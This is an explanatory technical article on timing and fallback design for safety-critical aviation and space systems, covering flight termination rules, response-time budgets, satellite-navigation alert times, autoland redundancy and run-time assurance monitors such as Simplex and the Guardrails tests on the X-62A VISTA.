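When a rocket is in trouble, the safest action may be to destroy it. On many American launches, an onboard *autonomous flight termination system* makes this decision. It repeatedly calculates where the rocket is and where its debris would land, and compares the results with limits that engineers set before launch.

American rules do not require such a system for every flight. eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, lists three ways to protect people outside the controlled area from a high-consequence accident. The operator can be ready to end the flight, show that a failure would do little harm, or show that the vehicle is reliable enough. "Little harm" means no more than 0.001 *conditional expected casualties*, the average number of people a failure would hurt if it happened. If a failure would have a one-in-100 chance of hurting two people,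 its value is 0.02, which is 20 times the limit, however unlikely the failure is. According to FAA workshop slides, operators in practice plan to end the flight when they cannot meet either of the other two conditions.

The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) covers rules for keeping rockets from straying over populated areas and for ending a flight before the safety system fails. A rocket also must not fly for long without valid position data, because the point where its debris would land may reach a town within seconds.

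This last rule can destroy a healthy rocket. In May 2017, Rocket Lab's first Electron was flying normally at an altitude of 224 kilometers when safety officials on the ground lost its data because a contractor had set up the receiving equipment incorrectly. Without the data, they could not know that the rocket was on course, so they followed the rule and ended the flight. An onboard system does not need that radio link, but it can still lose track of the rocket's position if its own sensors fail.

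The reliability requirement mainly addresses the opposite error, failing to stop a stray rocket. The Federal Register distinguishes "highly reliable" safety systems from "reduced reliability" ones, which operators may use when the conditional expected casualties are between 0.001 and 0.01. For highly reliable systems, section 450.145 of the launch rules requires a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 percent confidence, separately for the part aboard the rocket and any part on the ground. This means each part must work at least 999 times in 1,000, and a less reliable part would have at most a 5 percent chance of producing the evidence for this. Proving this with launches alone would take thousands of launches, so developers also use design analysis and component tests.

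The safety system is needed only when a rocket goes astray, so its failure rate of one in 1,000 uses can't be compared directly with the one in a billion flight hours that applies to airliners. If one launch in 50 went astray, a stray rocket would escape destruction about once in 50,000 launches. This calculation holds only if whatever sends the rocket off course does not also disable the safety system.

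On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, on April 20, 2023, fires in the booster cut its connection to the main flight computer, and the vehicle went out of control. The termination system detected this and fired its explosives as planned, but the vehicle then tumbled for about 40 seconds before it broke up over the Gulf of Mexico.

Nobody was reported hurt. In 40 seconds, however, a dropped object would fall almost eight kilometers without air resistance, and a rocket whose engines were still running could travel much farther. SpaceX strengthened the system before the second flight, in November 2023, and the system destroyed the upper stage after another failure on that flight. The system protects people below only once the rocket stops flying, so a test that ended when the explosives fired would have wrongly counted the first termination as a success.

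## What requirements does a deadline of seconds add?

A command must achieve its result by the deadline, not just be sent by then, as Starship's slow breakup shows. Engineers therefore work backward from the moment when the vehicle must be safe, dividing the time before it among sensing, computing, moving the controls and the maneuver. They call this division a *time budget*.

The requirements a time budget creates apply to both fixed rules and machine learning. The worked example, the satellite navigation alerts and the automatic landing systems in this section all use fixed rules.

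### A time budget for an approaching aircraft

Suppose a drone's radar detects another aircraft, the intruder, 1,500 meters ahead and closing at 100 meters per second. They will collide in 15 seconds. The drone needs 8 seconds to move out of the way once it starts to maneuver, so the time available before it must start is 7 seconds. These figures are invented.

| Step | Automation decides | Remote pilot decides |
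|---|---|---|
| Time to collision at detection | 15 s | 15 s |
| Time for the maneuver | 8 s | 8 s |
| **Time available** | **7 s** | **7 s** |
| Tracking the intruder | 3 s | 3 s |
| Computing | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Moving the controls | 0.7 s | 0.7 s |
| Remote pilot and radio link | none | 6 s |
| **Response time** | **4 s** | **10 s** |
| **Margin** | **3 s to spare** | **3 s too late** |

Tracking takes most of the response time because the radar sweeps the sky once a second, and the software waits for three more sightings before it accepts the first one as a real aircraft. A faster computer could save 0.3 seconds at most. The six-second allowance for the pilot and the link is optimistic, because many pilots respond slowly to TCAS.

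The same calculation sets a requirement for the radar. If *d* is the detection distance and *v* the closing speed, then

margin = d/v − maneuver time − response time.

The automation has no margin if the radar detects the intruder at 1,200 meters, and the remote pilot has none at 1,800 meters. The manufacturer can therefore fit a radar that reliably detects intruders beyond 1,800 meters, or let the drone maneuver without asking the pilot. The manufacturer also has to limit the closing speed for which it claims protection. At 125 meters per second, the aircraft close the original 1,500 meters in 12 seconds, which leaves the automation no margin.

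### The slowest response counts

The automation's four seconds must be an upper limit. Suppose it responds in 3.96 seconds 99 times out of 100, and in 8 seconds the other time. The average is still 4 seconds, but in one encounter out of 100 the drone starts its maneuver a second too late. The slow responses may come at the worst times, because the software has the most to compute when many aircraft are nearby.

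To set such a limit, engineers estimate each program's *worst-case execution time*, the longest it can take on a given processor without interruption. Tests can underestimate this time because they may not include the slowest combination of inputs. Engineers can instead calculate an upper limit from the program's structure and a model of the processor. If the model is right, this upper limit is safe, though often well above any time that occurs in practice.

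A program with a deadline needs a limit on its work. If a tracking program needs 0.75 milliseconds for each aircraft, a cap of 20 aircraft limits its running time to 15 milliseconds. Without a cap, its running time has no upper bound. The program also needs a rule for which aircraft to ignore when a 21st appears.

Programs that share a processor also delay each other. In the schedule below, flight control can interrupt tracking and avoidance, and tracking can interrupt avoidance. Each program must finish before it is due to run again.

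| Program | Runs every | Worst-case execution time | Latest finish after it is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight control | 20 ms | 5 ms | 5 ms |
| Tracking | 50 ms | 15 ms | 20 ms |
| Avoidance | 100 ms | 25 ms | 75 ms |

Avoidance has 25 milliseconds of work to do, and it takes longest to finish when all three programs are due at the same moment. Flight control and tracking use the first 20 milliseconds, and flight control then runs again until 25. Avoidance runs from 25 to 40 milliseconds, when flight control interrupts it, and again from 45 to 50. Tracking is then due again and finishes at 70, after one interruption by flight control. Avoidance runs again at 70 and finishes at 75 milliseconds.

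For independent programs with fixed priorities, engineers can find this limit without drawing the timeline. They look for the smallest *R* that satisfies

R = C + Σ ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ Cⱼ,

where *C* is the program's own worst-case execution time, and the sum covers every more urgent program *j*, which runs every *Tⱼ* and takes up to *Cⱼ*. The brackets mean rounding up. For avoidance, 75 = 25 + 4 × 5 + 2 × 15.

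Passing data from one program to the next adds more waiting. A radar reading that arrives just after tracking has started may wait 50 milliseconds for the next run, which may take 20 to finish. The data can then wait 100 milliseconds for avoidance to start and 75 for it to finish, then 20 for flight control to start and 5 for it to finish. The total is 270 milliseconds, six times the 45 milliseconds of actual computing, and it accounts for the 0.3 seconds in the budget.

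Multicore processors complicate this analysis because their cores run separate programs at the same time but usually share memory and the connections to it. A video program on one core can make the tracking program on another wait for data, even if the two programs are unrelated. If engineers measure a program's worst-case execution time with the other cores idle, the result may therefore be too low.

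If this interference lengthened all three execution times by 20 percent, avoidance would finish after 96 milliseconds, just in time. At 30 percent, the programs would need 104 milliseconds of computing in every 100, and avoidance would miss its deadline. Engineers can reduce the interference by reserving part of the shared memory for each core and limiting how often the other cores use the connections. They can also switch the other cores off, but this loses most of the benefit of having them.

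### Data that is still fresh

A system can decide quickly and still use old data. At a closing speed of 100 meters per second, a distance measured one second ago is wrong by 100 meters. If the measurement has a time stamp, the software can correct for the delay by assuming that the intruder has kept flying straight. But if the intruder is turning with an acceleration of 3 meters per second squared, the corrected position is wrong by 1.5 meters after one second and by 24 meters after four. The system therefore needs both time stamps and a limit on the age of the measurements it uses.

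*Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) treats old data and slow decisions as separate reasons to refuse a request. In its road-traffic example, an emergency vehicle requests a change of traffic lights from a roadside computer. The computer approves the request only if a recent check shows that nobody has tampered with its software. The *response margin* is the time the vehicle's approach allows for a decision, minus the time the decision took. The *freshness margin* is the maximum age allowed for the check, minus its actual age. If either margin is negative, the computer rejects the request and records whether the check was too old or the decision too late.

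The researchers combined simulated traffic with measurements from real hardware. A model that ignored the security check accepted every situation they examined, while one that included it accepted three quarters and refused the rest because the evidence was stale. Running the check less often, within the range the system permitted, hurt performance about as much as making decisions five times slower.

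The study's results partly reflect its choice to set the greatest allowed age equal to the time available for the decision, which makes every late decision also count as stale. An engineer who read a log that labeled late decisions as stale might shorten the interval between checks when the real problem was a slow computer. The study also measured delays rather than establishing worst-case limits, so it illustrates how to define the two margins but does not show that a system will always keep them.

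### What happens when a deadline passes anyway

A late output can be more dangerous than a missing one because it may look normal. A command to turn left may be correct when the software begins its calculation but steer the drone into the intruder three seconds later. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a hazard analysis method that treats late and missing outputs as separate failures. The receiving program can reject a command that arrives after its deadline, but it also needs a defined action to take instead.

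The Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority's *Part 10A Aeronautical Telecommunications Radio Navigational Aids* (2024) sets time limits for microwave landing systems, which guide airplanes to a runway by radio. If the error of the transmitter that provides left and right guidance stays outside the limits for more than one second, a monitor must stop the transmission and warn the staff. Any attempt to reset the transmitter or switch to a standby must succeed within that second, with no more than half a second without a signal. After a shutdown, nobody may try to restore the signal for 20 seconds. The transmission must also stop if the monitor fails.

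Silence is a sensible response here because a crew that loses its guidance can usually go around. The drone will collide if it does nothing, so its designers could have the software prepare a simple escape turn during each cycle and fly it if the next calculation is late. That turn may be worse than the one the software was still working out, but it is ready in time.

### Working at the moment of need

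Standards for satellite navigation distinguish between *availability*, the share of time the service is usable, and *continuity*, the chance that it keeps working through an operation that has begun. The Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority gives availability targets from 0.99 to 0.99999. At 0.99, the service could be unusable for almost 88 hours a year. This may be tolerable if crews know about an outage before the approach and can plan a different one.

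Losing the service during an approach is more serious. On approaches with vertical guidance, the chance of an interruption in any 15 seconds must be no more than eight in a million, or about one interruption in 520 hours of use. According to the European Union's *Safety of Life for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024), the operator of EGNOS, the European system that corrects and checks satellite positioning, announces planned outages at least 72 hours ahead and reports unplanned ones within two hours. A report that takes two hours can help a crew that has not yet left but is too late for one already on approach.

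An emergency function may also break long before anyone needs it. Suppose a part fails on average once in 10,000 hours, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours. A failure stays hidden for 500 hours on average, so the part is broken about 5 percent of the time. An automatic check before each two-hour flight would reduce this to about 0.01 percent. For automatic landing, EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) asks manufacturers to put such checks and their intervals in the manuals if the failure calculations depend on them.

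Manufacturers may not average a landing risk over hours of cruise, and EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.101 Applicability* (2022) does not let them reduce the failure probabilities for landing in very low visibility on the grounds that few approaches take place in such conditions. If only one landing in 100 takes place in thick fog, the manufacturer may not divide the failure probability by 100.

The need for availability also affects the design. Fenn and colleagues point out that using a monitor that only disconnects a faulty function means assuming that losing the function matters less than letting it misbehave. That assumption holds for the landing transmitter but not for a drone seconds from a collision, which also needs a backup that can fly the escape maneuver.

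### Authority settled beforehand

At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew had to choose between a controller and TCAS with less than a minute left. Alves and colleagues warn that the automation's estimate of the airplane's state can also differ from what people believe it to be. A crew in cruise has time to compare instruments and find out which is right, but a crew with seven seconds left does not. The design and the operating rules must therefore specify in advance who can start the maneuver, who can stop it and which command takes priority if commands conflict.

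For the drone, the rule might be that it maneuvers without waiting for the remote pilot's approval and that the pilot can cancel only with a deliberate action. The displays must also fit the rule. For example, when a pilot uses a head-up display as a backup for automatic landing, EASA requires that a display failure not lead the pilot to switch off a working autopilot and follow false guidance.

### Time-to-alert in satellite navigation

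Aviation already has a standard way to limit the slowest response. In satellite navigation, *time-to-alert* is the longest the system may take to warn the user once the position error exceeds the alert limit, which is the largest error a flight can tolerate without a warning. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, allows five minutes en route. The table gives the values in Sierra Leone's national version of the standard.

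| Phase of flight | Time-to-alert | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route | 5 min | 3.7 to 7.4 km | None |
| Near the airport, before the approach | 15 s | 1.85 km | None |
| Approach without vertical guidance | 10 s | 556 m | None |
| Approach with vertical guidance, basic level (APV-I) | 10 s | 40 m | 50 m |
| Approach with vertical guidance, stricter level (APV-II) | 6 s | 40 m | 20 m |
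| Category I precision approach | 6 s | 40 m | 10 to 35 m |

An airplane approaching at 70 meters per second on a normal three-degree slope descends 3.7 meters each second, or about 22 meters in six seconds. On a Category I approach, the decision height, where the crew must go around unless they can see enough to land, is about 60 meters (200 feet). If the guidance went wrong at that height and the alert took six seconds, the airplane could be down to 38 meters before the crew was warned. The crew should be looking at the runway by then, which gives them another way to notice the error. In thick fog they could not see the runway, so six seconds would be too long.

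EGNOS meets the six-second limit, and *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS*, by Renazé, Bourga and colleagues, breaks down how the time is used. The user's equipment has 0.8 seconds to process and display the alert, which leaves 5.2 seconds for the system. Ground stations take measurements once a second, so an error that begins just after one measurement may go undetected for a full second. A finished alert can wait up to another second for its broadcast slot, and transmission takes one more. That leaves about two seconds to collect the measurements from across Europe, compute and check the result, and pass it to the transmitter.

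Waiting and transmission therefore take up more than half of the system's share. Each of the two waits lasts half a second on average, so a budget based on averages would be a second too short. The engineers estimate that faster computing, fewer satellite links between ground stations and more frequent measurements could reduce the total to four seconds with no change to users' receivers. A special short alert message could bring the total close to 2.5 seconds, but receivers would have to be redesigned to use it.

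The short message also leaves less room for the code that detects transmission errors. Renazé and colleagues propose replacing the present 24-bit code with a 16-bit one, and argue that it protects the shorter message equally well. These are research results, not official plans for EGNOS.

### Fail-passive and fail-operational landing

Automatic landing has a second established model, which covers what must still work after a failure. An automatic landing system is *fail-passive* if a failure causes no significant change in the airplane's trim, flight path or attitude, but the system does not complete the landing and the pilot takes over. It is *fail-operational* if its remaining parts can complete the approach and landing after a failure.

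EASA gives typical designs for each. Two autopilots that compare their outputs can be fail-passive, because a disagreement reveals the fault but not which one is wrong. Three can be fail-operational, because the two that still agree can continue. Two autopilots can also be fail-operational if each has its own monitor. After the first failure, a fail-operational system must still behave as a fail-passive one.

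The decision height determines which type an airplane needs. Fail-passive systems are acceptable down to 50 feet. Below that, EASA requires a fail-operational system, though part of it may be a separate display that lets the pilot finish the landing by hand. An airplane descending at 3.7 meters per second is about four seconds from the runway at 50 feet.

| | Fail-passive | Fail-operational |
|---|---|---|
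| Lowest decision height | 50 feet | Below 50 feet, or none |
| After one failure | The pilot lands or goes around | The remaining system completes the landing |
| Permitted loss of the landing function | Once in 1,000 approaches, below the decision height | "Extremely remote," below the alert height |

Losing a fail-passive system once in 1,000 approaches is tolerable only if the pilot can take over safely. EASA requires manufacturers to demonstrate manual landings and go-arounds after such a loss, and the go-around must not need exceptional skill, alertness or strength. Boeing assumed roughly the same four seconds for an MCAS failure, but the landing pilot has a much easier task because they are already watching for the runway, know what a disconnected autopilot means, and take over an airplane that is still in trim.

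EASA requires a fail-passive system to detect and neutralize a failure automatically before it significantly affects the airplane's trim, flight path or attitude. It does not set a limit in seconds, so manufacturers have to work out the deadline for each fault from how quickly it would disturb the airplane. A fault that moves the elevators at full speed may leave the system only a fraction of a second.

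Fail-operational systems also have an *alert height*, which must be at least 100 feet and should not normally exceed 300. If one of the required redundant systems fails above it, the crew goes around, unless they can switch to an approach with a higher decision height. Below the alert height, they ignore the failure and continue.

Ignoring a failure close to the ground makes sense when the remaining system needs to work for only a few more seconds. From 100 feet, the landing takes a little over eight seconds at a steady descent. If the remaining system fails on average once in 10,000 hours, the chance that it fails in those eight seconds is about one in 4.5 million. A go-around from that height carries some risk, and the crew would have to recognize the failure and decide how to respond in those same seconds.

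This calculation holds only if the two failures are independent, so EASA asks for special precautions against redundant parts failing or disconnecting together.

### Seconds, minutes and hours

With more time available, most of these requirements become easier to meet. The table uses satellite navigation as its example.

| Requirement | Seconds available | Minutes available | Hours available |
|---|---|---|---|
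| Example | Warning of a wrong satellite position on a Category I approach (6 s) | The same warning en route (5 min) | Report of an unplanned EGNOS outage (2 h) |
| Response time | A proven limit on the slowest response, including every wait | A limit on the whole procedure, with time to repeat a step | A usual time may be enough if someone tracks progress |
| Fresh data | Time stamps and a strict age limit that the software enforces | The crew can compare instruments or ask the controller | Operators can wait for better data |
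| Missed deadline | An automatic fallback, ready in advance | The crew turns to a checklist or another plan | People restart the work or call in help |
| Availability | The function and any backup must already be working | The crew can restart a system or switch to a backup | Engineers may be able to repair it in time |
| Authority | The design and rules settle it before the flight | One person has the final say but can consult others | The people involved can agree on each case |

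## How can a simple monitor keep a complex controller safe?

A drone with a simple escape turn ready can fly it when its main software misses a deadline or issues a dangerous command on time. *Run-time assurance* (RTA) is a general design based on this idea. Engineers leave the main controller largely unchanged, however complex it is, and add a few simpler parts that can overrule it. The controller may be a neural network, a purchased program without records of its development, or a person. The monitors and backups described below follow fixed rules, except in one design for cars, where the monitor also uses the output of a learned function.

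### From Simplex to an aviation standard

Run-time assurance grew out of the *Simplex architecture*, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998 for upgrading a control system while it runs. A high-performance controller operates the machine, and a simpler, thoroughly checked one takes over if the first drives the machine toward danger. Lui Sha, who helped develop the design, applied it to aerospace in 2001 and called it "using simplicity to control complexity," according to *ASTM F3269*, an account of the later aviation standard by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who were members of the group that revised it.

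Keeping a vehicle safe is often much simpler than operating it well. A program that levels the wings and climbs can be far shorter than one that flies a delivery route through gusts and traffic. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the protective parts do not become harder to verify as the controller grows, and that engineers need not verify them again when the controller changes.

The standards organization ASTM International published the approach for drones in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The revised standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (F3269-21), calls the supervised controller the *complex function* and places four other parts around it.

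| Part | What it does | What it must guarantee | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Controls the vehicle in normal operation | Nothing that safety depends on | None required |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data and compares sources | The other parts receive only data they can rely on | Full level |
| Safety monitor | Compares the behavior of the vehicle or the complex function with a threshold | It detects danger early enough for a recovery and selects a single source of commands | Full level |
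| Switch | Connects the selected source to the vehicle | Only that source controls the vehicle | Full level |
| Recovery function | Brings the vehicle to a safe state or keeps it there | It works from every state in which the monitor may select it | Full level |

The safety assessment determines the "full level". Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if the complex function does a job that would normally require level A, all four surrounding parts must meet level A. The most demanding development work then goes into four small programs instead of one large one.

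A person can fill either the complex or the recovery role. In one of the standard's examples, a simple recovery function backs up a learning autopilot, and a pilot backs up the recovery function. In another, from the German Aerospace Center, a cargo drone ends its flight if it crosses a virtual fence, to avoid flying over a populated area.

Small programs can also contain mistakes. NASA writes some monitors for experimental drones and rovers in a language called Copilot, which translates a short specification into C code. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that proves that each monitor's C code triggers the same alarms as its specification at every step, whatever the input.

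The tool found several errors in Copilot itself. For example, a function that returns the sign of a number should return 0 for zero, but the translated code returned 1. A monitor using it to detect a climb would have counted level flight as climbing. The proof covers only the translation, so it cannot show whether the specification describes the right danger.

### A state can break no limit and already be lost

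A monitor's threshold for acting must come before the limit itself, such as the ground or a minimum distance from another aircraft, because at the limit it is too late to act. The monitor must act while the vehicle is still in the safe set, which is smaller than what Hobbs and colleagues call the *constraint set*, all the states in which the vehicle is breaking no limit.

A dive shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a jet is descending at *v* = 150 meters per second when the monitor detects the danger. The descent continues unchanged for a delay of *t* = 0.5 seconds, while the software decides and the controls move. The pull-up then slows the descent by *a* = 30 meters per second every second. The jet needs

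height = v·t + v²/(2a) = 75 + 375 = 450 meters.

Each further 0.1 seconds of delay costs 15 meters.

At 350 meters, the jet is still flying within its limits, but it can no longer avoid the ground because even a pull-up started immediately would take 375 meters. With the half-second delay, it hits the ground about three seconds later, still descending at 77 meters per second. At 400 meters, a system with no delay could save the jet, but a half-second delay makes recovery impossible. The safe set therefore depends on the response time as well as on the aircraft.

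Engineers usually express the safe set as a margin, *h*, which is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. For the dive,

h = height − v·t − v²/(2a).

At 500 meters, the jet has a margin of 50 meters.

ASTM separates the *predefined bounds*, which the vehicle must never cross, from the *trigger threshold*, at which the monitor acts. In the dive, the bound is the ground and the threshold is 450 meters plus some allowance for error. The threshold can change during flight, and in this case it should change with speed. At half the speed, the jet needs only about 131 meters, so a monitor that always acted at 450 meters would interrupt many harmless descents.

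### Checking the escape during flight

A single formula is enough for a straight dive, but a maneuvering aircraft is harder to describe. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses eight numbers for an F-16, including its height, bank angle and roll rate. Dividing each number into 100 steps gives 10¹⁶ combinations, far too many to check one by one before the flight.

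The *backup-set method* avoids this by checking only the aircraft's current state. Engineers choose a backup maneuver and a small set of states, the backup set, in which the vehicle can safely remain. In its backup set, a drone may hover away from obstacles, an airplane may circle in clear air because it cannot stop, and a spacecraft may follow an orbit that stays clear of its target.

Many times a second, the software simulates the backup maneuver from the current state for a fixed time *T*. It finds the smallest margin to any limit along the way and checks whether the maneuver ends in the backup set. In symbols, if φ(s) is the simulated state after *s* seconds, *h* is the margin to the limits and *h_b* is the margin by which a state lies inside the backup set, the overall margin is

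H = min { h_b(φ(T)), smallest h(φ(s)) for s from 0 to T }.

If *H* is zero or more, the vehicle has an escape that breaks no limit on the way and ends somewhere safe.

Both checks are necessary. If the pull-up of the jet at 350 meters is simulated for only two seconds, the jet ends the simulation 84 meters above the ground, so it has broken no limit. But it is still descending at 105 meters per second and would hit the ground less than a second later. The check on the final state would reveal this, because a jet descending at that speed is not in the backup set.

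The method is cautious because another maneuver might work where the chosen one fails. But it can be too optimistic, because the simulation checks only a limited number of moments. If these are 0.1 seconds apart, a jet flying at 150 meters per second travels 15 meters between checks. Small errors in the simulated motion also grow with time, which is a reason to keep *T* short. A larger backup set allows a shorter *T*, but engineers must then prove more before the flight.

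### Switching to a backup or adjusting the command

A Simplex system sends the vehicle either the complex function's command or the backup's. It doesn't restrict the complex function until the switching threshold is reached, which suits a last-second recovery. But the change is abrupt, and control may alternate rapidly between the two. If the switch returns control as soon as the vehicle is back inside the safe set, the complex function may immediately steer it out again. Designers therefore often *latch* the recovery, holding it until some further condition is met. Auto GCAS, for example, keeps control until the aircraft's path is clear of the ground.

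A continuous filter adjusts the command instead of replacing it. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a margin *h* for which some available command always satisfies

rate of change of h ≥ −α·h,

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. If α is 0.5 per second, a margin of 100 meters may shrink by up to 50 meters per second, but a margin of 10 meters only by 5. At zero, the margin may not shrink at all. The filter leaves a command alone if it obeys this rule. Otherwise, it calculates the closest command that does.

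Pilots and passengers may hardly notice such a correction, and the vehicle can operate near a limit for a long time. But the filter has to calculate how each command would change the margin. When the margin comes from a simulated escape, the filter must work out how small changes in the aircraft's state would alter the whole maneuver, which takes much more computing.

Singletary and colleagues avoid that calculation in their system, Guardrails, by *blending* the pilot's command with the backup's:

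command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

The blending parameter λ is e^(−βH) while the margin *H* is positive, and 1 when *H* is zero or less. The constant β sets how close to the limit the backup starts to dominate. When the margin is large, λ is almost zero and the pilot flies normally, but λ rises as the margin shrinks, until it reaches 1 at the edge of the safe set and the backup has full control.

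Suppose the pilot rolls toward a forbidden area at 60 degrees per second and the backup commands a roll of 30 degrees per second away from it. If the margin is a time in seconds and β is 1 per second, the aircraft receives these commands:

| Margin | λ | Roll command sent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.05 | 56 degrees per second toward the area |
| 1 second | 0.37 | 27 degrees per second toward the area |
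| 0.4 seconds | 0.67 | About zero |
| 0 | 1 | 30 degrees per second away from the area |

A larger β gives the pilot more freedom at a distance but makes the takeover more sudden, so a very large β amounts to a switch.

### The tests on the VISTA F-16

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails with the US Air Force Test Pilot School on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified to test flight software. The backup maneuver was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, which moves the aircraft away from a forbidden area. In five flights, the system completed fourteen test scenarios while a human pilot tried to break the limits.

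In one test, the pilot tried to fly through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then a floor of 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between them. The blending parameter never reached 1, so the pilot kept some control. In another test, Guardrails turned the aircraft parallel to the edge of a forbidden area, and the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll toward the area without success. The hardest tests combined the edge, the floor and a g-force limit, and in one of them the pilot tried several times over ten minutes to break the limits.

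The researchers report complete success, but when the pilot pulled hard, the measured force exceeded the limits of 0.2 and 4 g by fractions of a g. The commanded force stayed within the limits. The overshoot occurred because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the model assumes. The aircraft also bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against the altitude floor, as control shifted back and forth between the pilot and the backup. Giving the backup a larger share of control would have reduced the bobbing, but the researchers wanted the pilot to keep more authority.

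In some tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly. The guardrails did not control airspeed and had no limit on pitch or angle of attack, which the researchers now suggest adding. Like any such filter, they protect only against the dangers that their designers specified.

Fourteen successes are also too few to establish a low failure rate. If each scenario had a one-in-five chance of failing, all fourteen would succeed about 4 percent of the time. The floor was imaginary and more than three miles up, and some of the interventions developed over tens of seconds, so the tests are better evidence about holding an aircraft at a limit than about saving it at the last moment. Singletary heads a company that develops such safety technology, which is a reason to want independent tests.

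None of the reported tests had an AI pilot, although the researchers describe Guardrails as suitable for supervising one and the VISTA can fly under AI control. Their mathematical argument applies to almost any source of commands, but it assumes a simplified aircraft, no wind and an angle of attack of zero. Software could reverse its commands many times a second, faster than a human can move the stick, or keep up a combination of commands that no pilot would try. Either could expose differences between the real aircraft and the model that these flights did not reveal. The pilot could also take over from Guardrails, and did so to end one test, but an aircraft with nobody aboard would lack that protection.

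### Does the complex function then need little assurance?

Run-time assurance is appealing partly because it might make the complex function's mistakes almost irrelevant. If the surrounding parts work, the vehicle stays safe whatever the complex function commands. One of ASTM's aims is therefore to let manufacturers update the complex function after certification with as little new approval work as possible.

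Safety also depends on how often the backup has to work, which the argument leaves out. Suppose a recovery fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the complex function needs the backup once every 10 flight hours, the vehicle is lost about once in 10,000 hours. If it needs the backup only once in 10,000 hours, the loss rate falls to about once in 10 million hours. In this example, improving the complex function cuts the loss rate by a factor of 1,000 with the same monitor and backup.

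Hobbs and colleagues present run-time assurance as an addition to some confidence in the main controller, not a substitute for it. In its 2017 edition, ASTM told manufacturers to test the complex function properly and treated repeated recoveries during one mission as a possible sign that the function was not working well. Nagarajan and colleagues note that good evidence about the complex function can also count toward approval, because a manufacturer need not treat the function as a black box.

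The rescue can also fail, however rarely it is needed, if the monitor shares a bad sensor with the complex function, because the monitor may then miss the danger. In the dive, an altimeter that reads 100 meters too high would trigger the pull-up at a true height of 350 meters, too low for the jet to recover. DART's collision avoidance failed for the same reason.

The input manager's job is to prevent this. It can look for missing signals and impossible values, and check *dynamic consistency*, meaning whether independent measurements are physically compatible. If the altimeter shows the jet descending at 20 meters per second and another sensor shows 150, at least one of them is wrong. The input manager may not be able to tell which, and must then either use doubtful data or switch off the protection. Auto GCAS does not activate if a system it depends on has failed. That is tolerable when a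 competent pilot is flying, but much less so when the complex function is a program that nobody has fully verified.

A wrong model of the vehicle has much the same effect as a wrong altitude. Suppose the jet is carrying a heavy load and can slow its descent by only 25 meters per second every second, instead of 30. It then needs 525 meters to recover. If the monitor still uses 450 meters, the jet hits the ground at 61 meters per second, even though every part worked as designed.

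Engineers can calculate the safe set for a range of conditions and use the worst case. Here they would set the threshold at 525 meters, so a lightly loaded jet would pull up 75 meters, or half a second, earlier than necessary. This margin covers known variation, such as fuel and cargo, but causes more nuisance activations. It does not cover damage outside the assumed range, such as the torn wiring on the prototype air taxi at Cotswold.

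The backup may also be unavailable when the monitor selects it. For example, a jet flying too slowly cannot pull up hard. ASTM addresses this with *coverage*, which means the complex function may operate only where both a monitor and a recovery function work. If the monitor works at speeds from 60 to 200 meters per second and the recovery function from 80 to 250, the complex function may operate only from 80 to 200.

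Some designs also check each new command before the vehicle carries it out. If a command would leave no escape, the vehicle instead flies the last escape that passed the check. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this can guarantee safety even if nobody has verified the backup controller in advance, because the software has already simulated the escape. But an engine failure after the check can still make that escape impossible. Some tasks also have no equally good backup. Perseverance's backup option, for example, was to land without steering around hazards.

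Two monitors can also select opposite actions. If a jet is descending toward a ridge with another aircraft just above it, the ground monitor selects a climb and the traffic monitor selects a descent. The jet could escape either danger alone but perhaps not both, so it can be in the safe set for each monitor and outside the safe set for the two together.

ASTM's design allows only one selection to reach the switch, and manufacturers must have a clear rule for which monitor takes priority. The standard lets them choose the rule, and Nagarajan and colleagues say the problem needs more research. Always giving priority to avoiding the ground is simple, but it could send the jet into the other aircraft when a gentler climb would have avoided both. The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System, a successor to Auto GCAS, considers ground and air collisions together and can choose a maneuver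 to avoid both.

Guardrails combines its limits by using the smallest margin among them, and its level turn respects the floor, the ceiling and the forbidden area at the same time. This works well for fixed limits that the designers know in advance. But another moving aircraft may be in the path of the turn, and the VISTA tests did not include one.

### Letting the monitor and the complex function cooperate

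All these remedies tend to make the monitor more cautious, and an overly cautious monitor can stop a vehicle from doing its job. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha (2026), propose letting the monitor and the controller exchange information. Their work concerns road vehicles, and they tested it only in simulation.

An earlier system paired a learned driving program with a simple obstacle detector that uses laser measurements. The detector is certain to find any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance. Engineers can use this guarantee to calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. However, the detector cannot locate lanes, so the car may brake hard for a vehicle parked safely in the next lane.

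The new design lets the monitor and the driving program exchange information. When the monitor rejects a plan, it first reports the ignored obstacle to the driving program and requests a new plan. The car brakes only if the new plan also fails the check. The monitor also uses the driving program's estimates of lane positions to respond less strongly to obstacles outside the car's own lane.

The researchers made the driving program miss an obstacle in the car's lane. The car crashed in all ten runs without a monitor and in none with either the old or the new monitor. When the missed obstacle was in a neighboring lane, the car never crashed with any system, but it completed only one run in ten with the old monitor and seven in ten with the new one. In a separate simulator used to test the request for a new plan, the car completed 29 of 39 runs instead of stopping.

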